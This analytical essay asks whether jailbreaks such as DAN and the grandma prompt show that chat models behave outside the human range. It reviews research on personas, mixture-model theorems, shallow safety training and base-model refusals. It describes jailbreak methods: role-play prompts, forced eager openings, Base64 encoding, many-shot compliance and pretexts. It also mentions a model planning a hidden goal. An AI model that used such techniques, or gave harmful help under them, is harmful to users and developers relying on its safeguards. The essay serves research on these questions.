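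The writer also suspected that OpenAI cared mainly about avoiding embarrassment during normal use. If so, a determined user's success is weak evidence about whether the company could control its models if it tried hard. Andréoletti takes the opposite view of the incentives, which is more convincing now than it would have been in 2023 because companies have since put money and effort into their defences.

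Some people who worry about AI catastrophe have not wanted to rely on jailbreaks either. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, accepted that some people cite jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, but denied that the community concerned with existential risk made this argument.

Commenters on the 2023 post replied that the effort needed to provoke bad conduct is informative. We would not consider a grandmother dangerous if someone had to drug her before she became violent, but we would if mild insults were enough, however peaceful she was the rest of the time. Another commenter observed that a model can do what its user wants and still be misaligned with the company that trained it to refuse.

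Judged by how much effort it took to jailbreak, the ChatGPT of early 2023 did badly. Writing a good prompt took work, but anyone could then paste it in, and the later versions of DAN almost always worked. The systems that took AISI's experts hours to jailbreak did much better. By this standard, misalignment is a matter of degree and varies between models. To apply the standard to the imitation bound, we would also need to know how much persuasion it takes to get the same recipe from a person, and the commenters had no figure for that.

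A model can supply its own excuse for complying with a harmful request. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after harmless training on mathematics or code, reasoning models sometimes talked themselves out of refusing. One strategy was to assume, without being told, that the user had innocent reasons. The requests were still harmful, so the word "misuse" may still apply, but no clever prompt caused the models to comply.

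Whether we call the result misuse or misalignment matters little for the imitation bound if no person would have done the same. Unlike a knife, a person can refuse to help with a crime, and imitating people was attractive because the system would behave like a person. The more serious part of the misuse objection is that people can be tricked too.

### What the view still has to show

Andréoletti compares chat models with people who hold the rule against serious harm. The reference human in the imitation bound may not hold that rule, because a base model's demonstrators include people who would gladly share a dangerous recipe. Andréoletti notes that the most cruel material is a tiny fraction of the internet, but even a small group of demonstrators is part of the human range. One commenter argued that the grandma prompt just tricks a well-meaning assistant, so defenders of the view have to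 show that the relevant people would refuse even if they believed the user's story.

Defenders of this view must also show that the model is doing more than voicing a character. A commenter argued that under a DAN prompt the usual assistant remains aligned but is no longer the one answering. Andréoletti replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. That is the right test for a company deciding whether to release a model, but a model could fail it while still imitating people, who often write dialogue for villains.

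The failure must also be a failure of imitation, but chat models learned to refuse mostly in safety training. Byrnes (2023) gives the critic some support in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, which offers the opinion that most of a chat model's inclinations come from its original training to predict text.

Some evidence also comes from a base model, Olmo-3-7B. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that changing the punctuation and spacing at the start of the model's reply raised its rate of harmful answers to unsafe requests from 0.2% to 42.4%. Formatting does not affect a person's willingness to help with a crime, so fragile refusals may begin before safety training. But a model that predicts text can also use formatting as a clue to what kind of document it is continuing, so both rates could be reasonable imitations of different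 writers.

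## The view that compliance is imitation of a character

If a base model can use a line break as a clue to what kind of document it is continuing, it can learn much more from a DAN prompt. People have written many stories about machines that escape their makers' control. When a passage introduces such a machine and someone then asks it for something forbidden, the text is likely to continue with the machine's reply, which is unlikely to be a polite refusal. On this view, a model that complies with DAN has successfully imitated people who write villains and rule-breakers, which is well within the human range.

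The pseudonymous writer janus made the general argument in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Earlier theorists had debated whether it would be safest to build agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions. As Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators* (2023), janus thought language models were instead simulators, which can produce a character with goals without having those goals themselves.

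Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing a chatbot's behavior as role-play because this lets people use everyday words such as "belief" and "desire" while remembering that the system behind the character is not human. They consider the metaphor imperfect because an actor usually has one part, while a chatbot keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. The range narrows as the conversation continues, with each word the chatbot generates committing it to one branch of a tree of possible stories.

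If compliance is imitation of a character, that would explain why the same prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next, as DAN 5.0 did. This is only weak support for the view, because any system that samples its words at random could show the same pattern.

### The assistant as one character among many

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, apply the idea to chat models. They argue that a base model learns to write as a vast range of personas because it cannot predict text well otherwise. In one story that a Claude base model completed, Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue such a story, the model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants.

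Later training refines one persona, the Assistant. Each reply that the developers reward is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The model ends up with a range of possible Assistants, and the text of a conversation can still shift it within that range.

Some odd results fit this account. Models trained to put security flaws into code later expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. By the same reasoning, a model can speak as DAN when a user asks it to without becoming more like DAN elsewhere.

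In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including a remark about hiding a secret goal. Claude continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard aim of rogue AIs in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded that goal, so the model probably took it from the stories. DAN's early claim that it could access human thoughts seems to have come from fiction in the same way.

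A prompt can also change the Assistant without introducing a new character. Some jailbreaks consist of a long series of invented exchanges in which the Assistant agrees to everything. According to *The Persona Selection Model*, these jailbreaks work because the exchanges give the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with all requests.

The commenter who argued that the assistant stays aligned while DAN answers relied on a similar view. In the discussion of *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, this commenter held that only something with preferences can be aligned or misaligned, and that each persona has preferences but the model as a whole has no single set of them. The commenter therefore compared asking whether the model is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed.

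The commenter did not extend this defence to the grandma prompt, where they thought the assistant itself had believed a false story. The user does ask the model to speak as a grandmother, so both descriptions may be partly right. Still, DAN is the clearer case of one character replacing another.

### How a prompt changes the odds

The view has a simple mathematical form, called a mixture model. The probability that the model gives to a piece of text is a weighted sum:

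P(text) = w₁P₁(text) + w₂P₂(text) + …

Each P is the probability of the text in one kind of document, such as a helpful assistant's conversations or a story about an unrestricted AI. Each w is the weight of that kind of document before the prompt begins. As the model reads the prompt, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the kinds of document in which those sentences are more likely. With only two kinds, each new sentence multiplies the odds of the first kind by how many times more likely the sentence is in the first kind than in the second.

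Suppose the odds against the unrestricted character start at a million to one, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely in that character's documents as in the assistant's.

| Sentences read | Odds for the unrestricted character | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1 to 977 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| 25 | 34 to 1 | 97% |
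| 30 | 1,074 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the first ten sentences, almost nothing seems to happen. Then the character takes over within about ten more.

The same arithmetic shows why a bare request often fails. If people ask for weapon recipes about equally often in both kinds of document, the request barely changes the odds, so the assistant character still replies. Safety training may also offer less protection than it seems to. If it made the unrestricted character a thousand times rarer, the user would need only ten more sentences, because ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024. Conversely, if the assistant character is a thousand times more likely than the unrestricted one to refuse, one refusal in the conversation cancels about ten of the user's sentences.

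The example treats each sentence as new evidence. Repeating one sentence twenty times would shift the weights much less, because a repeated sentence soon becomes easy to predict in any kind of document. The weights must also apply to documents and not just to speakers, because a DAN prompt is mostly a user's description of DAN and contains few of DAN's own words.

### What Wolf and colleagues proved

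Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this picture into a theorem. They give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and split the model into a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. The split itself assumes very little, because any probability distribution can be written as such a sum. The theorem gets its force from three conditions on the ill-behaved part:

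- It has some weight α above zero before the prompt begins.
- Its text stays recognisably different. On average, each sentence it produces must shift the log of the odds towards it by more than a fixed amount β, however long the text already is.
- It stays bad. Its average score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt whatever.

Under these conditions, there is a prompt that brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any small ε. The prompt needs at most about this many sentences:

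[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

If the weight is one in a million, each sentence doubles the odds (a β of about 0.69) and ε is 0.01, the formula gives 29 sentences, close to the 30 in the example above.

The theorem guarantees only that a prompt can make the model behave as badly as its ill-behaved part. If that part gives dangerous answers half the time, the theorem does not guarantee a prompt that gets them every time. The commenter who compared models to the human race first said that the theorem allowed a user to make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, whereas a usable recipe is much longer.

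The third condition is demanding too. It requires a villain whom no prompt could reform, and fictional villains reform quite often.

Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common defences. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the prompt the user needs, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's good replies counteract the user's prompts, so the user has to write more in total. Generating n replies and showing only the best-behaved one adds just ln(n)/β sentences to the required prompt.

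They then tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model with safety training. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used that instead. About three sentences from the copy were enough to make the ordinary chat model disagreeable too. An opening instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

Their estimates for β ranged from 5 to 20 across the behaviours and models they tried, so a typical sentence multiplied the odds by at least 148. The doubling in the example is very weak evidence by comparison, and a short role-play prompt could be enough. The estimate for the base model was about a fifth as large as for the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, which would help a user who wants to bring it back.

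This is good evidence that text can pull a chat model towards a different character in the way the mixture predicts. It is weaker evidence about DAN, because disagreeableness is a mild fault and a specially trained model wrote the prompts.

### What Su and colleagues proved

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, cite DAN and the grandma prompt as examples of the jailbreaks they want to explain. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a cake, and a query, the wording around it. A jailbreak keeps the concept and changes the query, for instance by placing the request in an imaginary world without ethics. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query changes how likely each one is.

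Under their first theorem, a base model that fits its training text well will also reproduce the harmful material in it when someone asks directly. The guarantee weakens as that material gets rarer, because the limit on the model's error for harmful prompts is the limit for all prompts divided by the share of prompts that are harmful. If the overall limit is 1% and harmful prompts make up 1% of the total, the limit for harmful prompts is 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

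The second theorem carries the heading "Jailbreak is unavoidable". It puts the chance that an attacker finds a working prompt at no less than

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(aₑ)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and aₑ rises with the attacker's power to shift the model's answers and when harmful answers outnumber safe ones. The factor γₛ measures how heavily training has concentrated models in the region that the attacker cannot push them out of. If that concentration is strong enough, γₛ becomes so large that the formula falls below zero and rules nothing out. The heading is therefore too strong for a model with very good safety training.

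The theorem also uses a generous definition of success. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if harmful answers have a total probability above some threshold, which Su and colleagues say should be very small. At a threshold of 1%, the attacker might need 100 attempts to get one harmful answer. The later versions of DAN worked almost every time, so the theorem explains a much lower success rate than people had already seen.

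The character view depends most on the assumption that safety training leaves harmful answers possible. Su and colleagues note that other researchers had extracted such answers from chat models just by changing how the program samples words. Su and colleagues attribute this to the penalty that keeps a chat model close to the earlier model it was trained from, because the penalty preserves the possibility of any answer the earlier model might have written.

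To test this diagnosis, they changed the penalty. For harmful requests, they compared the new model with how the earlier model responded when the same request included a reminder to follow ethical standards. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of human-written jailbreaks similar to DAN fell from 37% to 31%. This drop fits their explanation, but it is small.

Both papers help explain how a short text can bring out behaviour that safety training had made rare. Neither proves that the behaviour is humanlike. The theorems would still hold if the ill-behaved part of the model came from a fault in training and resembled nothing a person ever wrote. The case for imitation also depends on the premise that people wrote the characters, which is easy to believe of DAN.

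### Where chat models depart from the mixture

A pure mixture would continue any document as its author probably would, but chat models do not always do this. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening lines of a guide to making a biological weapon, with no assistant in the text, it always changed the subject.

They also had it continue a user's message in which a coin toss was about to decide between a task Claude tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It made the coin land on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Some of the Assistant's preferences had evidently spread into text that was supposed to be the user's.

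Some newer models refuse every DAN prompt, possibly because the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. In that case, the model may play DAN and still withhold the recipe. Alternatively, developers may have trained the model on so many DAN prompts followed by refusals that it now predicts a refusal after a DAN prompt.

The view easily explains both outcomes, which is also a weakness. Either one fits, because compliance is taken to show that the prompt selected a villain and refusal that it did not. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a given behaviour supports their model.

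Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any person or character would count against this view. Machine-found suffixes seem to produce such behaviour, since no character would become more helpful after reading gibberish. Marks and colleagues reply that these strings exploit faults in the underlying model and corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant, much as a novelist's drinking might change how a character behaves. That is plausible, but it means that some jailbreaks need a second explanation. DAN does not need one, because its prompt specifies which character to play.

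### Predicting people without resembling them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objects to describing language models as imitators or simulators. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting what people write is a harder task than being a person, so it would be surprising if training on that task produced a system that thinks as people do. A predictor does not have to resemble what it predicts, just as someone can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without resembling a handaxe.

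The argument is strongest against the part of the imitation bound that concerns ability. A person who publishes a large number followed by its prime factors may have started with the factors and multiplied them. A model that reads the number first has to find the factors to predict the next line, which is far harder than multiplying them. Training therefore keeps rewarding the model for abilities that the writer never needed.

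A milder version of this applies to DAN. A thriller writer who invents a rogue chemist usually cannot supply a working procedure, but a model playing the chemist has also been trained on chemistry textbooks. Its reply can combine one author's character with another's knowledge, and perhaps no single author could have written it.

We can infer less about conduct from this argument. A system that can play the assistant, DAN or a grandmother on request does not have a character the way a person does, so how one persona behaves is a poor guide to how the whole system will behave. But a good predictor will write a villain's lines much as human writers do, however strange its inner workings are. Those workings matter more in situations that human writing does not cover, where the system may extend the pattern in ways no person would. Human writing does cover the situation in DAN prompts, because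 stories about disobedient machines are common.

The difficulty of a task also doesn't reliably indicate what kind of system will come from learning it. Human brains predict sights and sounds, and the result is a human mind, even though predicting them perfectly would take more than human intelligence.

Marks and colleagues leave the matter open. The possibilities they describe include an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask, and something like an operating system, which runs the character and has no aims of its own. Outside conversations, chat models usually write much as base models do and show no sign of coherent goals. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the stronger versions of the alien agent view.

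### The whole system answers the user

A weapon recipe is the same whether a user gets it from DAN or from the assistant. Andréoletti's reply to the commenter, that the safety of the whole model is what matters, relies on this point.

Andréoletti accepts that a persona is more like an agent than the model is, and divides alignment by default into two claims: that developers can easily train a well-behaved assistant, and that they can easily make it so dominant that no realistic prompt brings out another persona. Andréoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second claim but only weak evidence against the first. The commenter agrees that the assistant is not dominant enough, so the two disagree less about DAN than their language suggests.

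Looking at personas one at a time can also miss what the whole system does. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then mislead the user even though neither persona lies, because Bob does not know the answer and Alice never gets the question.

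A defender of the imitation bound therefore has to show that both the characters and the switching between them are humanlike. This is fairly easy with DAN, because the user openly asks for the switch and authors often write villains on request. But an author can consider what a reader might do with the text, and it is unclear what in the model would do the same. Counting DAN's replies as imitation also makes the bound much less reassuring, since it then allows anything that some author might write for some character.

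Developers may still be able to make the assistant harder to displace. The commenter was encouraged by work that tracks how far a model has drifted from its assistant persona and steers it back. Wolf and colleagues likewise recommend methods that control a model while it runs, because their proofs apply only when nothing but the prompt can change the model's behaviour.

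## The view that the prompts test safety training, not imitation

A third view of DAN is that a successful role-play prompt defeats only the training that developers add after a model has learned to predict human text. The imitator in the argument for the bound has no such training, so the prompt's success doesn't settle how well the underlying model imitates humans. People who take this view think a chat model is the wrong thing to test, so they need not claim that its compliance is humanlike.

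The later training affects compliance as well as refusal, so neither is pure imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards a chat model for doing what users ask, and the model may play DAN because it learned to obey instructions rather than because a writer would continue the text that way. Cohen and Hutter similarly contrast imitators with planning agents trained "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and a chat model falls somewhere between the two.

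A critic could answer that developers penalise a chat model for straying from its base model, so its behaviour should still tell us something about imitation. Cohen and colleagues give a short proof that closeness doesn't carry over like this. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how easily samples from one distribution, P, give themselves away as not coming from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

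Suppose people never recite a certain recipe, a base model trained on their writing recites it 1% of the time, and the chat model recites it 2% of the time. Then D(people‖base) is about 0.010 and D(chat‖base) is about 0.004, both tiny. But D(chat‖people) is infinite, because the chat model sometimes recites the recipe and people never do.

The example also shows a gap in the third view. The base model's 1% is already an imitation error, and a jailbreak might work by making that error more likely. Before attributing a jailbreak's success to safety training alone, defenders of this view have to check that the base model imitates well.

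### Two ways safety training can fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes for the jailbreaks of the time, one of which they called "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The DAN prompt contains detailed instructions for playing the character, including an instruction to start replies with the character's name. In human writing, a refusal would be unlikely to follow such an opening.

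The other cause is "mismatched generalization". A model's original training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so it may understand a request written in a form in which it never learned to refuse requests. The clearest example is a request encoded in Base64.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. A prompt that made the model begin with an eager agreement got GPT-4 to comply with 22% of them. When the required opening was only a greeting, it complied with 6%. Encoding the request and the reply worked on GPT-4 34% of the time but on GPT-3.5 Turbo only 3% of the time, mostly because the weaker model couldn't interpret the request.

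Wei and colleagues' results for role-play are good evidence for the third view. One popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. Claude even refused a harmless request placed inside the same prompt, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Other attacks still worked on Claude. For every one of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried on it succeeded. The role-play prompt's success rate seems to have depended mainly on whether the developer had trained against that kind of prompt.

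Their explanation of DAN fits the view less neatly. It describes a conflict between objectives, and predicting human text is one of the objectives that push the model to comply. DAN therefore tests safety training against what the model learned by imitation, and the result depends on both.

### How far into an answer the training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer safety training changes a model's predictions. They took 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer. At each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers, they computed the KL divergence between the predictions of a chat model and those of its base model, for both Llama 2 and Gemma.

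The chat model's predictions diverged widely from its base model's for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but after that the two were similar.

A little probability shows why training might stop there:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Training can make the whole harmful answer rare by reducing only the probability of its opening. If that probability falls from 50% to 0.1%, while the probability that the model continues from the opening to the rest of the answer stays at 80%, the probability of the whole answer drops from 40% to 0.08%. But when a prompt gets the model to produce the opening, the model still completes the answer 80% of the time.

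Qi and colleagues found this pattern. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat model went on to give harmful content 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57% of the time. Without a supplied opening, the Llama 2 and Gemma base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions, but these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0% when the reply began with an apology and the words "but I cannot".

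We would expect both results from a good predictor of human text, because people usually continue as they began, whether they are refusing or giving instructions. Qi and colleagues point out that human trainers don't naturally write examples in which someone starts a harmful answer and then stops to refuse.

So the researchers made such examples artificially and trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 of them, mixed with ordinary requests. Given harmful openings of 5 to 40 tokens, the trained model produced harmful content only 3% to 5% of the time. The examples were not coherent as ordinary writing. The model became safer by learning a pattern that people hardly ever produce, which suggests that safety and faithful imitation can conflict.

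This applies only indirectly to DAN, because Qi and colleagues put words into the model's reply, whereas a DAN prompt can only ask for them. But Wei and colleagues' explanation of DAN also relies on the opening of the reply, so the two accounts are compatible.

Safety training can go deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) repeated the token-by-token measurement on models given safety training in stages. The staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100.

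Later training also seems to change how replies begin in mathematics, where safety is not involved. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, reinforcement learning changed a model's predictions most at the first two tokens of its reply. Supplying two well-chosen tokens raised the Olmo base model's accuracy on a set of math problems from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. If safety training often works the same way, then once a jailbreak has changed the opening of a chat model's reply, the rest may be fairly close to what its base model would write. The compliance would then be better evidence about imitation than the third view suggests.

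### Refusals before safety training

Base models refuse some harmful requests, which they would not do if refusal came entirely from safety training. Dolly had seemed to support that view, because it answered most forbidden questions without a jailbreak. But in *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

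The base models may have refused because their training text included ChatGPT's refusals. Two of the three, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, were released after ChatGPT, and commenters pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma's training text for unsafe material and that Qwen's probably included text written by earlier models. LLaMA 1's refusals are harder to explain this way, because its web text predates ChatGPT and it still refused about half of the requests.

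LLaMA 1's refusals were of a different kind, tending to be short and blunt, and the model often claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The researchers' best guess is that this reflects how often people write online that they can't help because they don't know how. If so, the refusals were real imitation, but of people who didn't know how to help rather than people who objected to the request.

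A base model's refusals also depend on how the text labels the speaker. In a later check, Pythia, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the text named only a user and an assistant. It refused all of them when the text began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict much less scrupulous behavior from a henchman than from an assistant.

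Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeEvo* that newer base models refuse some harmful requests. On one set of requests, Llama 3 refused 48%, Qwen 2.5 refused 35% and Mistral refused 16%. In each network, they found a small group of components, less than 1% of the total, that could produce refusals alone. Switching off this group ended the refusals and, on another set of requests, raised the rate of harmful compliance from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of random components had a much smaller effect.

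Safety training seems to build on these early refusals. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, Kissane and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal in the chat model. Adding the pattern to the base model made it refuse far more often, and removing it nearly eliminated refusals. The transfer worked less well in LLaMA 1.

The third view therefore needs correcting, because safety training strengthens a habit of refusing that the model had partly picked up from text. A jailbreak defeats both the imitated part and the part that training added. But the imitated part was weak. Base models often comply with a request that has no jailbreak, so DAN has less to overcome in them.

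Developers are also making imitation harder to separate from safety training. Wei and colleagues suggested bringing human values into the original training, and some researchers have since tried it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using language models to turn harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding regular reflections on safety to the training text cut the success rate of one set of attacks on a base model from 9.9% to as little as 1.0%. If a base model trained like this refused to play DAN, it might be imitating other language models more than people.

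### How further training changes compliance

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) show how much a jailbreak's success rate can depend on training that has nothing to do with DAN. They further trained chat models on harmless material, such as school mathematics problems, using six training objectives. They then tried five kinds of jailbreak, including a version of DAN and a one-line request to play an unrestricted assistant.

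After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of training objective made little difference, but by 200,000 to 400,000 tokens the results differed. Compliance with DAN rose fastest under supervised fine-tuning, which makes the words of example answers more probable, and under a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It rose least under ORPO, which combines the two methods.

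Supervised fine-tuning is plainly a form of imitation. The model learned to copy correct solutions to mathematics problems, and as a side effect it became more likely to play DAN. Yong and Bach found a similar weakening of refusals after harmless training in reasoning. The training probably wore away refusals that the developers had added earlier, as the third view would predict. The change is not evidence that the people who wrote the solutions were willing to help with crimes.

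The averages show a less clear pattern than the trends. Across all five jailbreaks and all amounts of mathematics training, average success rates ranged from 6.8% for ORPO to 11.5% for a method that penalises drifting from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning, at 8.5%, did better than the penalty method. On the other three kinds of material, all six methods averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%. ORPO also learned from pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so its advantage may come partly from those examples.

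Vennemeyer and colleagues started from models that already had safety training. Their results show that later training can change compliance, but they don't show how a base model would respond to the same prompts.

### The reply that the bound concerns advanced imitators

Defenders of the bound can also say that the models of 2023 were not good enough to test it. Cohen and Hutter's claim is about a "sufficiently advanced" learner, one that imitates people well, so it is no surprise if a poor imitator behaves as no person would. They add that an advanced learner will probably find a better explanation of its data if that explanation is close to the one it already has. A model that had learned a narrow rule about refusing would then move towards the human rule, provided its data contained cases where the two rules differ.

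This is a fair reading of the claim, but it could excuse any failure, because defenders can always say that a model that misbehaved was not advanced enough. To avoid this, they need a measure of imitation that doesn't depend on jailbreaks, such as how well a model predicts unseen human writing.

Models have become more resistant to jailbreaks since 2023, as we might expect if the reply is right. However, developers improved safety training and filters during the same years that models became better at predicting text, so we can't tell from the trend which change was responsible.

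Comparisons between models released at about the same time suggest that the developer's choices matter more. Claude v1.3 and GPT-4 came out within weeks of each other and responded very differently to role-play. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among recent models. GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for extreme causes such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without any jailbreak. Gemini is unlikely to have been so much worse at predicting human text. AISI's finding that resistance is hardly related to ability supports the same conclusion.

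A more advanced imitator might play DAN more convincingly instead of refusing, in which case the growing resistance of chat models would be a sign that developers have trained them away from imitation. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator given the start of a story about a superintelligent AI would continue it as a human author would. They argue that no author could plan a real takeover, but that reassurance rests on the limits of human ability and doesn't help with a recipe that many people already know.

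### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the same role-play texts to base models and to people and compare what they write next. The studies of base models described above include no human comparison, and most used bare requests, not stories.

The base models should be trained only on text written before ChatGPT's release, since later text contains chatbots' refusals and many copies of DAN. LLaMA 1 would qualify but is weak by current standards, so researchers might have to train a better model on old text. They would also need to try each prompt in many layouts, because Olmo's refusals were so sensitive to formatting.

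The people would read the same text and write what they thought came next, which is the base model's task. A separate group could answer as themselves, because someone who would write DAN's lines in a story might still refuse a stranger who asked for the recipe. For safety, an invented secret that is dangerous within the story could replace the recipe. People might reveal it more freely than a real recipe, so the test would be better for comparing people with models than for measuring people's willingness to do harm.

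Judges would guess which continuations people wrote, without being told, and record whether each continuation gave the secret away. If about half of the people complied, the margin of error would be roughly 10 percentage points with 100 participants per text and roughly 5 with 400.

If most people wrote DAN's boast but left the secret vague, while the base model spelled it out, the imitation itself would be outside the human range, and safety training could not explain the result. If people and the base model complied equally often, a chat model's compliance with the same text would be no evidence against the bound. Repeating the test with base models that are increasingly good at predicting human text would check the reply about advanced imitators. If that reply is right, the gap between models and people should shrink.

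## The view that models are deceived as people are

Someone who hands over something dangerous after hearing a convincing lie has not necessarily abandoned any principle. In some jailbreaks, the assistant persona may similarly stay in place and keep its ordinary moral rules, but apply them to a situation the user has made up. This kind of compliance might therefore be well within the range of human behavior.

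### The argument from gullibility

A commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* applies this view to the grandma prompt. If a grandmother really had recited the recipe at bedtime, the user would already know it by heart, so hearing it again would do no further harm and might comfort someone in mourning. The commenter adds that the recipe is very short and hardly a secret. The commenter concludes that answering was reasonable given the user's story, and that believing a lie it couldn't check makes the assistant a "sucker" but leaves its values intact.

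The commenter thinks that many jailbreaks invent circumstances in which answering would be right, and that this works only because the model has learned some human morality. The second claim is weak, because the model might have learned only that helpful replies tend to follow sympathetic stories, and it would then respond to the grandma prompt in the same way.

Another commenter compared a jailbroken model to the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, a child who destroys an alien planet because he thinks he is playing a simulation. Someone replied that Ender didn't know what he was doing, whereas jailbroken models seem to know that the request is bad. Evidence from inside models can test that claim. We would call a person unethical if they fully understood that murder was wrong but let someone talk them into it without any threat or reward. A better parallel to Ender would be a model that explains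 how to start a car without the keys because the user claims that a relative is having a heart attack.

Whether an answer is reasonable also depends on how likely the story is to be true. Let p be the probability that the user is honest, B the good done by answering an honest user, and H the harm done by answering a liar. Answering does more good than harm on average only if

pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H).

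If the possible harm equals the possible good, answering is worthwhile only if the story is more likely to be true than false. If the harm is 50 times as great, the probability that the story is true must be above 98%. Pointing out that the recipe is no secret amounts to arguing that the possible harm, H, is small. That is harder to argue for the malware and drug instructions that Clyde also gave.

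The story that a grandmother recited weapon recipes at bedtime is almost certainly false, and the commenter admits that almost no human would fall for it. A well-meaning model that is more gullible than any person will sometimes do things that no person would do. The gullibility argument can therefore defend the model's values, but the imitation bound still fails unless people fall for comparable stories.

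### How people respond to pretexts

People fall for some pretexts. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues tested this on nurses who didn't know they were in an experiment. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, none of whom had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug whose label set a daily maximum of 10 mg, and said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived.

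Hospital rules forbade telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses started to carry out the order before a hidden observer stopped them. The pills were harmless. In interviews afterwards, about half of those who had obeyed said they hadn't noticed the overdose, and the rest had assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. Only one nurse had questioned who the caller was. The nurses who trusted the doctor's judgement fit the commenter's description well, because they applied a sensible rule to a false claim they couldn't easily check.

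Rank and Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. Their caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose. Because the researchers changed three things at once, nobody can say which mattered most.

That uncertainty makes it hard to apply the results to chat models, which resemble each group in part. Like Hofling's nurses, a chatbot has no colleague to ask and only the word of the person making the request. But like Rank and Jacobson's nurses, it is familiar with the dangerous substance, and it refuses to give the recipe when a user asks plainly. The model's failure looks more human if the chance to consult colleagues protected the later nurses than if their knowledge of the drug did.

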